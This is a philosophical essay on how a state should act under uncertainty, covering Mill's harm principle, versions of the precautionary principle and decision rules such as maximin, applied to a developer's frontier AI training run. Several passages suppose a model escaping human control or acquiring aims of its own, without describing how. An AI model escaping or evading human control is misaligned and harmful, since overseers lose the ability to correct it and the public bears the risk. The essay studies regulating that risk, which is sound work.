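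Nearly everything people do has some remote chance of contributing to a catastrophe. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) examines theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others. Such theories have to say what happens when it is uncertain whether an overriding reason applies. The reason hardly ever matters if it counts only when it certainly applies, but it becomes absurdly demanding if it counts at any probability. Huemer finds that these theories are also in danger of generating paradoxes. A cut-off between the two extremes can lead to one, because risks that each fall below the cut-off can together exceed it.

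The officials could sensibly reply to the man with the telescope that a story becomes less believable as its claims grow, so p falls when he raises L. But they have no way to tell how fast p falls, and if it falls more slowly than L rises, the product of the two still grows. They therefore need some reason to dismiss his story before they multiply p by L.

### Plausibility in place of probability

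Jensen, in *The moral foundation of the precautionary principle*, and Petrenko and McArthur (2011) propose extending the harm principle with a test for which threats justify intervention. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Petrenko and McArthur hold that the state may act on a threat even when nobody can assign it a probability, if the harm is severe enough and scientifically plausible.

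Their argument starts from the sliding scale. Everyone who applies the harm principle to risk accepts that a more severe threat can justify state intervention at a lower probability. If the harm is severe enough, the required probability is so small that its exact value hardly matters. The state then only needs to check that the threat is scientifically plausible, which it can do without estimating a probability.

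The sliding scale shows that even a very small probability of a very large harm may be enough to justify state action. It does not follow that the state may act when it has no idea whether the probability is even that large. To support that conclusion, Petrenko and McArthur need plausibility either to guarantee some minimum probability or to justify coercion by itself.

Plausibility in David Resnik's sense doesn't require a minimum probability. He stresses that we may find a threat plausible and still think it all but impossible. Martin Peterson's version of precaution does set a minimum, but a very low one. It rules out any option that has a probability above zero of an outcome worse than some fixed limit. This rule would exclude the telescope unless the officials were certain that the man was wrong.

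Jensen is more cautious about how far liberals can take the idea. *The moral foundation of the precautionary principle* starts from the European Commission's interpretation of precaution, under which the state may restrict people to prevent "unacceptable" harm to others. Jensen thinks liberals have serious trouble saying when a risk becomes unacceptable. He finds two liberal arguments for precaution reasonable, one based on irreversible harm and the other on widespread fear of harm, but he is unsure when other considerations may override them. He also suspects that the Commission covertly relies on a risk-averse weighing of expected costs and benefits, which the liberal version was supposed to avoid.

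The argument from irreversible harm is the better of the two for AI. A government that wrongly delays a training run can allow it later, although people who needed its results in the meantime may have suffered permanent harm. If a model permanently escapes human control, nobody can correct the mistake. The argument from fear is riskier. Fear is unpleasant and can disrupt people's lives, so it is arguably a harm. But if fear were enough to justify a ban, people could restrict anything by fearing it strongly enough, and Mill wrote *On Liberty* largely to prevent that.

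Using plausibility as the test either completes Mill's principle or abandons it, depending on how much is required for a threat to count as plausible. Mill required real grounds, but not a measured risk. The state has such grounds if scientists can identify a cause that could produce the damage and have evidence that it exists, or is liable to exist, in the case at hand, even if nobody can estimate the probability of harm. With this threshold, the plausibility test fills a gap that Mill left.

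Resnik's weaker sense does not fit Mill. Someone who thinks a threat is almost impossible has almost no reason to expect it, even if the theory behind it is elegant and coherent. A state that used force because of such a theory would fail to meet Mill's demand for definiteness, at least on the evidential reading.

Requiring threats to be plausible determines which ones count, but not how much weight each should get. Jensen, Petrenko and McArthur all want the state's response to be proportionate to the harm, but a proportionate response to a 5 per cent risk would be excessive for a one-in-a-million risk of the same harm. If the state knows only that a threat is plausible, it can justify acting but can't work out how strong its response should be.

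### Whether imposing a risk wrongs people

Some philosophers would reject the formula even if everyone knew the probabilities. Simons reports their complaint that it lets people impose the harms of their activities on innocent victims whenever they stand to gain more than the victims stand to lose. He illustrates this with an example from the legal scholar Gregory Keating. Equipment has crushed a technician during a football World Cup broadcast, and his colleagues can save his life only by interrupting the match for half an hour. If each of a billion viewers would suffer a ten-millionth as much as a dying man, their combined suffering would equal that of a hundred dying men, so under the formula, his colleagues should keep broadcasting. Keating thinks inconvenience never adds up to the loss of a life, however many people it affects.

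Simons contrasts this with a more familiar case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Lowering speed limits to 50 miles an hour would save many lives, and drivers would mainly lose convenience. Yet few people think society has a duty to do it. Simons concludes that neither pure cost-benefit analysis nor a ban on all such trade-offs can be right.

We could ask whether the risk wrongs anybody instead of adding everything up. Edwards sketches an argument that the state may impose a legal duty only if breaking it would give someone else a grievance. The public would have a grievance if the developer's model caused a catastrophe. It is harder to say whether exposing people to the danger gives them a grievance even if nothing goes wrong. The philosopher Joseph Bowen points out that theories that give harm a central role, such as Feinberg's, would be simpler if being at risk were itself a harm.

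*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) begins with a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour, with one bullet in the revolver. The gun does not fire, and the neighbour never finds out. The neighbour has suffered no injury or fear, but the man has surely violated his rights. Bystanders could have used force to stop the man, the state may punish him, and no amount of enjoyment would excuse him.

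A right not to be exposed to risk would forbid almost everything, although it is the obvious explanation of why imposing a risk can be wrong. Anyone who makes toast creates a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, but argues that a good enough reason can justify the infringement, as when someone takes another person's medicine to save his own life. Smith objects that a wish for toast is a very poor reason to infringe anybody's rights, and if it is good enough, the right is worth almost nothing.

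Another answer is that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Smith shows that a player can keep the risk below any threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000, and the man picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance that he kills his neighbour is 1 in 600,000, so he would violate no right, but most people would still want to stop him.

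A threshold also gives people a reason to spread a risk around. In a case that Smith takes from McCarthy, a landowner can dump a poison in a pond, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming his one neighbour, or in a river, where it has a 1 in a million chance of harming each of a million people. If the threshold lies between these probabilities, he wrongs the neighbour by using the pond but wrongs nobody by using the river. Yet if the million risks are independent, the poison in the river has about a 63 per cent chance of harming at least one person.

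Some AI dangers resemble the river example. A model that helps fraudsters may put each member of the public at very little risk while making it nearly certain that somebody loses their savings. Extinction is different because it would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it is as high as the probability that it happens.

### What would count as abnormal

Smith keeps the threshold but changes what it measures. He thinks "risk" sometimes refers to how probable an outcome is and sometimes to how abnormal it would be. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation, beyond the action itself. If the neighbour died in a fire caused by making toast, people would ask whether the wiring was faulty, why the fire spread and why nobody put it out. If he died in a game of Russian roulette, his death would need no further explanation, however many revolvers the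 man had to choose from, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers and nothing kept it out of that one.

Abnormality in this sense depends on how much explanation an event would need, not on how rare it is. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is extremely improbable, but no set needs more explanation than another. Smith ranks possible situations from most to least normal. He measures how abnormal a harm would be by how far down the ranking one must go, starting from the most normal situations in which someone performs the action, to find one in which it causes the harm. The distance is zero for Russian roulette and large for toast. He proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to harms whose abnormality falls below some threshold.

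This distinguishes the roulette player from the man making toast, which a probability threshold could not do. It also prevents people from diluting a danger by spreading it across a group, because if it would be normal for someone in the group to be harmed, it must be normal for at least one particular member to be harmed. Smith tentatively suggests that abnormality matters because a person is not fully responsible for a harm that results only when some independent factor, such as a gas leak, intervenes, whereas the roulette player would be fully responsible for a death whatever the odds.

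The proposal has a drawback. Suppose fences and penalties keep people away from the poisoned river, so that a victim would have had to climb a fence and ignore the law. Smith accepts that using the river might then violate nobody's rights, even if the population is so large that someone will probably be harmed. Critics may reasonably think that a probable death matters even if it would take a lot of explaining. Smith allows that people could have a right against both kinds of risk, which would meet this objection but make the proposal depend on probabilities again.

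Smith's account looks promising for a state that has no probabilities, since the state can use it to condemn a dangerous act without them. But the state still has to know what is normal, and there are several ways to understand "normal" for a technology without precedent.

"Normal" could mean normal by the standard of past experience. A global catastrophe caused by a machine escaping human control would then be highly abnormal, because none has ever happened. But this standard would excuse every new danger the first time it arose, including the first nuclear reactor with a faulty design. Chisholm and Clarke, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, limit ordinary calculations of expected benefit to outcomes within "the normal range of human experience". A record of past machines is just as poor a guide outside that range. The judgment also depends on which record people choose,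 because new technologies have often surprised the people who built them.

"Normal" could also mean "as the designers intended". A catastrophe would then always be abnormal, since no developer intends one. This definition is too generous to a developer who has good intentions but no safeguards.

On the most useful meaning, which is closest to Smith's own, the question is whether the disaster would need a special explanation, given what people know about how the system works. Safeguards matter here as the fences do at the river. A model's escape would need such an explanation if several well-tested, independent safeguards had to fail together first, but not if nothing stood in its way. But researchers who disagree about how likely an escape is will often also disagree about whether it would need a special explanation. One may think training tends to produce models with aims of their own, so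 an escape would be unsurprising, while another thinks it would take a chain of strange accidents. Smith notes that the assessment can also depend on how detailed the description of the action is. "Training a model" may seem safe even if "training a model whose abilities nobody can predict" does not.

A disaster isn't normal just because we know of nothing that would prevent it. Nobody knows of anything that would keep hostile visitors away from the telescope, but their arrival would still need a great deal of explaining, because there is no reason to think they exist. A death in Russian roulette would need little explaining, because everyone knows there is a bullet. The public's complaint against the developer is therefore strongest if there is good evidence that training can produce a model with both the ability and the tendency to escape, and that the existing safeguards might not stop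 it. This is close to Mill's demand for an adequate cause. It leaves open what the state should do while that evidence is incomplete, and whether the developer or the state has to provide what is missing.

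## Weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle

Precautionary principles apply when evidence is incomplete, and some also specify who must supply the missing evidence. A weak precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures against serious threats. A strong one holds that the state must restrain a threatening activity until its proponents show that it is safe enough. Many versions lie between these two, and an argument for or against one often does not apply to the others.

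### Harm, evidence and response

The philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson found a common structure in these principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows them in listing harm, uncertainty and action as the elements that most versions share. We can combine the three in a conditional statement that if a threat is serious enough, and the evidence for it is good enough, then somebody must take a specified action. A principle becomes stronger if it applies to less serious threats, accepts weaker evidence or demands more action. For example, a school follows a very strong principle if it closes for a week whenever one parent reports a rash.

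Three texts state the precautionary principle differently. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted, is probably the best-known weak version. The standard strong version is the statement in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on at a weekend meeting. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the Commission, the European Union's executive, meant to apply the principle.

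| Text | How bad must the harm be? | How good must the evidence be? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | It may fall short of full certainty; the text sets no minimum | Governments may not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven; the text sets no minimum | People should take precautionary measures, and the proponent bears the burden of proof |
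| European Commission | Effects that may breach the level of protection the Union has chosen | A scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern | Officials decide whether to act, and any measure must be proportionate and open to review |

The Rio Declaration sets the highest threshold for how serious a threatened harm must be. The Wingspread Statement sets almost no threshold, so read literally it covers a new playground where children might bruise their knees.

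The two texts differ much less on evidence than their reputations suggest. Both specify proof that is not required before acting, but neither specifies how much evidence is enough. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar class Wingspread as strong because they read it as requiring measures whenever severe damage is possible, regardless of cost or likelihood. Its wording is slightly milder, since it requires people to examine the full range of alternatives, but it does not rule out their reading.

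Only the Commission sets a minimum standard of evidence. Scientists must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate it as completely as they can, but they don't have to quantify the risk or agree about it. Officials should take account of a minority view if the scientists who hold it are recognised as credible. By this standard, officials could consider the danger of a training run if a respected minority of scientists feared it, while the man who feared for the radio telescope would first need support from astronomers.

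The texts differ most in the response they require. Rio rules out only one argument for delay, so a government can still justify doing nothing by arguing that a measure would cost too much or exceed its capabilities. Wingspread says that people should take measures but does not specify which ones. The Commission's options range from a total ban to a research programme or a public warning, and it accepts that doing nothing may sometimes be the right decision. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar call the Commission's version moderate because it treats a possible disaster as a reason to act that other reasons can outweigh.

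Suppose we extend all three formulations from the environment to a developer who wants to train a much stronger AI model. Under Rio, officials could not allow the training run merely because nobody had proved it dangerous, but they could allow it for other reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, they would first have to order a scientific evaluation. Under Wingspread, the developer would have to make the case for safety.

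### Acts, evidence and procedure

People who argue about the precautionary principle often have different rules in mind. Some mean a rule for choosing actions, some a rule about evidence, and others a rule of procedure.

David Resnik's and Stephen Gardiner's versions of the principle are both about acts. Resnik's requires reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. Under certain conditions, Gardiner's requires choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

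The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a rule for weighing evidence that gives gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Harris and Søren Holm with the objection that anyone who keeps discounting the evidence on one side will end up with false beliefs. But such a rule can govern what people assume for a particular purpose without changing what they believe. For example, toxicologists usually set a limit for humans by dividing the dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit is 0.5. A toxicologist who enforces this limit need not believe that 0.6 would hurt anyone. She has no good evidence either way, and she will drop the assumption when she gets some.

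Rules of procedure specify how to reach a decision, and the best known of them reverses the burden of proof. Normally, whoever wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous, but under a reversed burden, whoever wants to sell it has to show that it is safe. If nobody knows anything about the product, it stays on the market under the normal rule and off the market under the reversed one. The burden matters less as evidence accumulates, because good evidence would settle the case under either rule. Under deep uncertainty, the choice of who bears the burden can nearly decide the case by itself.

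A reversed burden of proof can be light. The usual proposal requires the seller to prove safety to some threshold, though critics sometimes assume he would have to prove absolute safety, which nobody can do. A developer who only had to pass a short list of tests could meet the burden easily. If the state bore the burden instead but could act on any suspicion, the developer would have very little protection.

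European law puts the burden of proof on producers for some products and on consumers for others. Companies must win approval before they sell medicines, pesticides or food additives, so they must do the scientific work themselves. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations must show the danger. The Commission allows officials to shift the burden to a producer in a particular case but refuses to make that a general rule. Most experts agree with the Commission insofar as they do not think precaution in itself calls for bans or a reversed burden, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015).

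The best argument for reversing the burden of proof is that a company may have an incentive not to look too closely at its product's risks if the law treats the product as safe until somebody proves otherwise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alessandra Arcuri makes this point and suggests sharing the burden. Those who want to regulate an activity would produce some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents would then have to supply information about it. This would suit AI fairly well, because outsiders can give reasons for concern about a model, but its developer holds most of the test results.

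### What Mill could accept

The weak principle is easy to reconcile with Mill on two of the three readings of "a definite risk of damage". If "definite" means determinate, the state has to identify a specific duty or victim, which the weak principle allows. If "definite" is about evidence, the state needs good grounds before it uses force, but these can fall well short of certainty. Officials can then satisfy both Mill and the Rio Declaration by coercing people only when they have good grounds, without waiting for proof.

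The probabilistic reading of Mill's principle does conflict with the weak precautionary principle, at least if it requires a chance of harm that people can calculate. When nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe, Mill's principle would bar officials from giving the developer orders because of that uncertainty, which is the kind of reason for inaction that the weak principle rules out. Officials could still fund research or warn the public.

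The Commission's "reasonable grounds for concern" sounds much like the evidential reading. Its harm requirement is less Millian, because a threat counts if it may breach the Union's chosen level of protection, and the Commission calls the acceptable level of risk a political decision. Politicians could set the level of protection so high that almost any activity would breach it. Mill would want them to show that the interest they were protecting deserved to count as a right.

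A strong precautionary principle counts ignorance against the person who wants to act. This is the opposite of Mill's harm principle on its evidential and probabilistic readings, under which a state that knows nothing about an activity has no grounds for restraining it.

The determinate reading leaves a little room for reversing the burden of proof. The marriage laws that Mill defended did this by requiring a couple to show that they could support a family. Someone could argue that developers owe the public a duty like the one he thought parents owe their children, and must establish that a powerful model is safe before they train it. But when Mill demanded guarantees from liquor dealers, he was responding to a known evil. The argument would support a reversed burden for a few activities with a recognised capacity for grave harm, but not Wingspread's call for a precautionary approach "to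 all human endeavors".

### Evidence for science and evidence for protection

The case for precaution starts from the fact that a scientist and a regulator can reasonably respond differently to the same evidence. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new chemicals, 100 are harmful, and a laboratory can apply either a strict or a lenient standard of evidence.

| | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
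| Harmful chemicals caught (of 100) | 60 | 90 |
| Harmless chemicals wrongly flagged (of 900) | 9 | 90 |
| Share of flagged chemicals that are harmful | 87 per cent | 50 per cent |

A scientist writing a textbook will prefer the strict standard, because a false finding would mislead everyone who built on it, while a missed one can wait for a later edition. The regulator has to consider the people who will be exposed in the meantime. The lenient standard keeps 30 more harmful chemicals off the market, along with 81 more harmless ones. If we count only the harm from mistakes, the lenient standard is better whenever letting a harmful chemical through is more than 2.7 times as bad as banning a harmless one.

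So the regulator can act on evidence too weak to justify a scientific conclusion, without overrating the science. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who overlook this and wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. But the reasoning favours the lenient standard of evidence only if missed dangers are worse than false alarms. If the chemicals were treatments for a deadly disease, it might favour the strict one. Nobody knows the corresponding error rates for warnings about AI, so a government could apply the distinction between sufficient evidence for action and sufficient evidence for a scientific conclusion, but it could not repeat the calculation.

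Timing is another reason for precaution. Some harms appear ten or twenty years after exposure, and the Commission points out that people can reduce such risks only at the time of exposure. In 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, speaking for small island states, told climate negotiators, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI.

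### The record of late action

The philosopher Daniel Steel argues from history that governments have often responded to serious environmental problems after long and costly delays, and have much less often rushed into expensive action against a threat that turned out not to be real. If regulators tend to err toward delay, they have a reason to correct for it.

Steel partly blames cost-benefit analysis for delays in taking precautions. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he objects to relying exclusively on cost-benefit analysis because it supports a precaution only if somebody can show that the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. When the science is too uncertain to show this, officials wait. Steel therefore proposes a rule for choosing decision-making methods, which is to avoid any that scientific uncertainty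 can paralyse.

To apply Steel's rule to a particular threat, officials must specify the harm, the evidence required and the response, and he gives them a procedure for doing so. They first choose a safety target and count a failure to meet it as the harm. They then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that they can apply consistently, meaning that the principle must not also condemn the precaution it recommends. Of the precautions that pass this test, they choose the cheapest. Under one version he favours, society would phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism.

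Asbestos and leaded petrol are standard examples of delay in this literature. American doctors warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would endanger the public, after refinery workers had died of lead poisoning. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s. The European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* uses the phase-out to discuss whether governments should require proof of harm before acting or act on weaker evidence.

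The agency had earlier published a volume of fourteen such histories, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. A hostile review, Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), said the precautionary principle represented "the cowardice of a pampered society". A more serious complaint is that people choose these cases with hindsight. Anyone looking for early warnings that governments should have heeded will find the ones that came true. If there were twenty warnings with equally good evidence and fourteen were right, governments should have acted on all twenty. If there were two thousand, acting on all of them would have meant 1,986 needless restrictions. We can't learn which from the fourteen histories, because they leave out the warnings that came to nothing.

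Mistakes of excessive precaution are also harder to see because, as Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar remark, it is difficult to miss what we never had. A harmful product that stays on the market eventually makes people ill, but a harmless one that a government bans may never be shown to be safe.

Steel's defenders can answer that companies have a strong incentive to publicise bans that turned out to be pointless, so if critics can find only a few costly examples, that is some evidence that there are not many. This argument applies to products that companies were already selling, but not to inventions that people never pursued because they expected a ban.

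Even if we take the record at face value, it supports the weak principle much better than the strong one. People had fallen ill from lead before the doctors gave their warnings, so the state had real grounds for expecting damage. Mill's principle, on the evidential reading, would have allowed the state to act, and its mistake was to wait for more evidence. The case doesn't show how often warnings come true when they rest on a plausible mechanism and nobody has been hurt yet. Steel's version about catastrophes would cover those warnings too, so it needs other support, such as the fact that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

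### Two precautionary arguments about AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They draw their standard of evidence from a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which required precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. They leave the form of regulation to later work.

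They reach this conclusion in two steps. First, they contend that precaution has become a general principle of international law, spreading from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. This claim is disputed, and they acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the legal debate was ongoing. Second, they argue that the right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials, including against grave threats that remain uncertain.

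Advocates of a strong precautionary principle cite some precedents that support only a weaker one. In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights relied on the principle when it found against Romania for failing to seriously evaluate certain industrial risks or inform the public about them. A state could follow that ruling by studying frontier AI and publishing what it found. It would take a further argument to show that the state must also stop someone from training a model.

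Druzin and colleagues also think it logical to reverse the burden of proof for AI developers, who are in the best position to understand their own products. They would keep an AI product off the market until people fully understood its potential adverse effects. This standard is much stricter than showing that a product is safe enough. It would have kept aspirin off the market, because aspirin was sold for decades before doctors connected it with a dangerous illness in children. Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support, and that the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach.

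Proponents of the precautionary principle can fall back on the more defensible claim that precaution permits states to regulate without requiring them to. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government that already wants to restrain an AI developer needs no more than this from international law. It would still have to satisfy Mill's harm principle separately, because a treaty can allow a restriction without justifying it.

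In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that if states and companies could coordinate perfectly, humanity would not absolutely need to solve the technical problem of controlling AI. It could "just" apply the precautionary principle and avoid any experiment, anywhere, that carried a "non-trivial risk" of creating an uncontrolled AGI. He uses AGI to mean an AI at least as good as human experts at practically any cognitive task.

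The harm here is losing control of such a system, the evidence is whatever makes a risk non-trivial, and the response is to refrain from the experiment everywhere. This demands far more than Rio but covers far less than Wingspread. The word "anywhere" is essential because a country that stopped alone while its rivals carried on would give up the benefits and might remove only a small part of the danger. Bengio doesn't think the necessary coordination exists, so he isn't proposing here that one government halt its own developers.

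It is hard to decide which risks are non-trivial. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. He says a figure like that is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's wager, where an infinite stake makes even a vanishing probability decisive. He also says such polls are not enough to drive policy by themselves, and he relies on arguments about how an AI could acquire dangerous goals as well. An opponent who put the chance at one in a billion would call it trivial, and the rule does not specify whose estimate should count.

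In response, Bengio asks for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Price similarly places a heavier burden on those who dismiss the danger. Both demands are easier to accept as conditions for ignoring a risk than as conditions for being allowed to run an experiment. On the evidential reading, Mill could accept a ban on the experiments Bengio has in mind, but the state would need grounds for thinking that a particular experiment was one of them before stopping it.

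## Choosing without probabilities

Suppose the government has real grounds to fear that the developer's training run will end in catastrophe, but nobody can say how likely that is. Under the weak precautionary principle, officials may not use the uncertainty as an excuse to delay precautions, but they still have to decide whether to allow the run. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and we can compare them by applying each to the same invented figures.

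| | If the AI proves safe | If the AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | +40 | −10 |

Restriction still yields 40 because weaker models bring benefits too. The −10 is what people lose when restriction prevents a catastrophe. The table leaves out the possibility that restriction itself causes a disaster.

### What the rules recommend

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 if officials proceed and −10 if they restrict, so they should restrict.

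Under minimax regret, officials choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the result they get and the best result they could have had. If the AI proves safe, officials who restricted it get 40 instead of 100, a regret of 60. If it proves dangerous, officials who proceeded get −1,000 instead of −10, a regret of 990. Since 60 is less than 990, this rule also favours restriction.

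Calculating expected value requires a probability of danger, p. The expected value is 100 − 1,100p for proceeding and 40 − 50p for restricting. These are equal when p is 60/1,050, or about 5.7 per cent, and officials should restrict only if p is higher. If the experts agree only that p is between 1 and 20 per cent, the range does not determine which option has the higher expected value, because proceeding is better at 1 per cent (89 against 39.5) and restricting is better at 20 per cent (30 against −120).

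Officials could use Laplace's method and treat the two outcomes as equally likely. Proceeding would then be worth −450 and restricting 15. But the result depends on how they list the outcomes, and they could just as well list twenty, only one of them dangerous. That would make p 5 per cent, and proceeding would be the better choice, worth 45 against 37.5 for restricting.

Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem because they use no probabilities. They lead to the same choice here only because of the figures used. If a safe AI were worth 10,000 instead of 100, restricting it would carry a regret of 9,960, and officials minimising regret would proceed. Officials using maximin would still restrict it, because maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option.

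Philosophers disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret is the precautionary rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and adding iron acetate might save it. The lake's death counts as −12, and the harm the chemical would do to animals that drink from the lake counts as −5. If people add it and the lake dies anyway, they lose 17, while the most they can lose by doing nothing is 12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But if they do nothing when the chemical would have worked, their regret is 7, and if they add it in vain, their regret is only 5, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson defends maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo.

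A national ban on dangerous training runs could fail, just as the chemical could fail to save the lake. If foreign developers ignored the ban and caused the catastrophe anyway, the country would suffer both the catastrophe and the losses from the ban. Adding that possibility to the table makes the worst case slightly worse under restriction, so maximin favours proceeding, even if the ban would very probably have worked.

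### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's core principle

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their place in society. He thought maximin plausible under three conditions: people have no reliable probabilities, they care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and they could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree, and Rawls did not recommend it as a general rule.

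Stephen Gardiner (2006) turned this into what he calls the Rawlsian core precautionary principle, which says that people should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold. He illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50, but if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might well choose the $100 gamble.

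Gardiner also required the threats to be realistic, which excludes one man's fear that a radio telescope would attract hostile visitors. This requirement works as a plausibility threshold, so officials again have to set one without relying on probabilities they don't have.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures our intuitions about the central cases. It argues that a few different precautionary practices, drawn from navigation, capture them better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. A ship's captain in fog may slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn without comparing the worst outcomes of two courses. This fairly describes how careful people behave, but Gardiner's principle can still be right about the narrower case of a choice between two options, one of which may be ruinous.

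### Whether little is lost by restricting AI

For AI, the most doubtful of Gardiner's conditions is that people care little for the gains they would give up. Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2024* (2024) argue that even Rawls's choosers don't meet this condition, because they are dividing up goods that everyone wants by definition, and so must care at least a little about getting more. The objection is stronger for AI. A government might dismiss the extra 60 points in the table if they stand for better films, but if they stand for a cure for cancer, cancer patients will not agree that they care little about it.

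Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People could then care a great deal about a cure and still refuse to risk extinction for it. This reading makes the condition easier to meet, but it also requires officials to refuse even a tiny risk of extinction unless they can dismiss it as unrealistic, which is the problem Huemer found with overriding reasons.

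Gardiner applies the condition loosely. He thinks climate change meets it because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy and small compared with the possible damage. By that standard, a cost of 60 against a loss of 990 might also meet the condition.

Whether AI meets the condition also depends on the restriction. A permanent ban would give up everything that stronger models could bring, while a month of safety tests would give up very little. Suppose the tests lose 2 points instead of 60 if the AI proves safe, and still save 990 if it proves dangerous. Officials who go by expected value should then require the tests if the probability of danger exceeds about 0.2 per cent. So Gardiner's principle can support restrictions on frontier AI that give up little, without supporting a ban, if those restrictions would avert the catastrophe.

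### Sunstein's objections and replies

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has considered whether regulators who lack probabilities should follow maximin, using AI as one of his examples. He addresses four objections to the rule.

One objection is that the argument is trivial. If a dollar would remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, people should pay it, and they don't need a theory to know that. Real disputes concern precautions that require large sacrifices. Drastic cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would raise energy prices and probably cause unemployment and poverty, and eliminating the worst cases for AI would sacrifice large gains in money, health and safety. Sunstein concludes that the real question is whether to follow maximin when people must give up a great deal, which means dropping the condition that they care little for the gains.

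Economists have also objected, originally against Rawls, that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes probabilities that the choosers do not have. He concedes that it has force when they know the range within which a probability lies. If the probability of danger in the table lay between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, proceeding would be worth more than 99 on average and restricting about 40, yet someone following maximin would still choose restriction.

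Maximin may be reasonable when officials know nothing about the probability and unreasonable when they know that it is tiny, but a range of 1 to 20 per cent fits neither case. In his reply, Sunstein doesn't establish how wide a range must be before officials may ignore it and look only at the worst case.

Sunstein uses his two Labradors to answer Friedman and Savage, who denied that uncertainty exists. An observer could calculate the dogs' subjective probabilities from their choices about cars and strangers, but the dogs can still face dangers whose real odds they don't know. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and sees no basis for an answer.

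The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually find a frequency, make an estimate or at least agree on a range. He grants this, but he thinks that cases of pure uncertainty do arise and that we face some of them now.

When regulators do have a range, they can sometimes decide by break-even analysis. In Sunstein's example, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can assign probabilities within that range, but even the lowest figure exceeds the cost, so the regulation should go ahead. By the same method, it would be a mistake to ban a technology that does $500 million of harm but brings at least $600 million of benefits. The method fails when the range includes both gains and losses, as it does in the table, where restriction leaves people 60 worse off if the AI is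 safe and 990 better off if it is dangerous.

Sunstein ends with a qualified defence of maximin. The rule makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, neither option offers hugely greater gains, and following the rule does not cost an enormous amount. Regulators can often judge whether these conditions hold without knowing any probabilities. Suppose one option could bring 10 or −5 and another 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first, but the second is more sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters. Maximin looks much better if that one-point difference is a matter of life and death.

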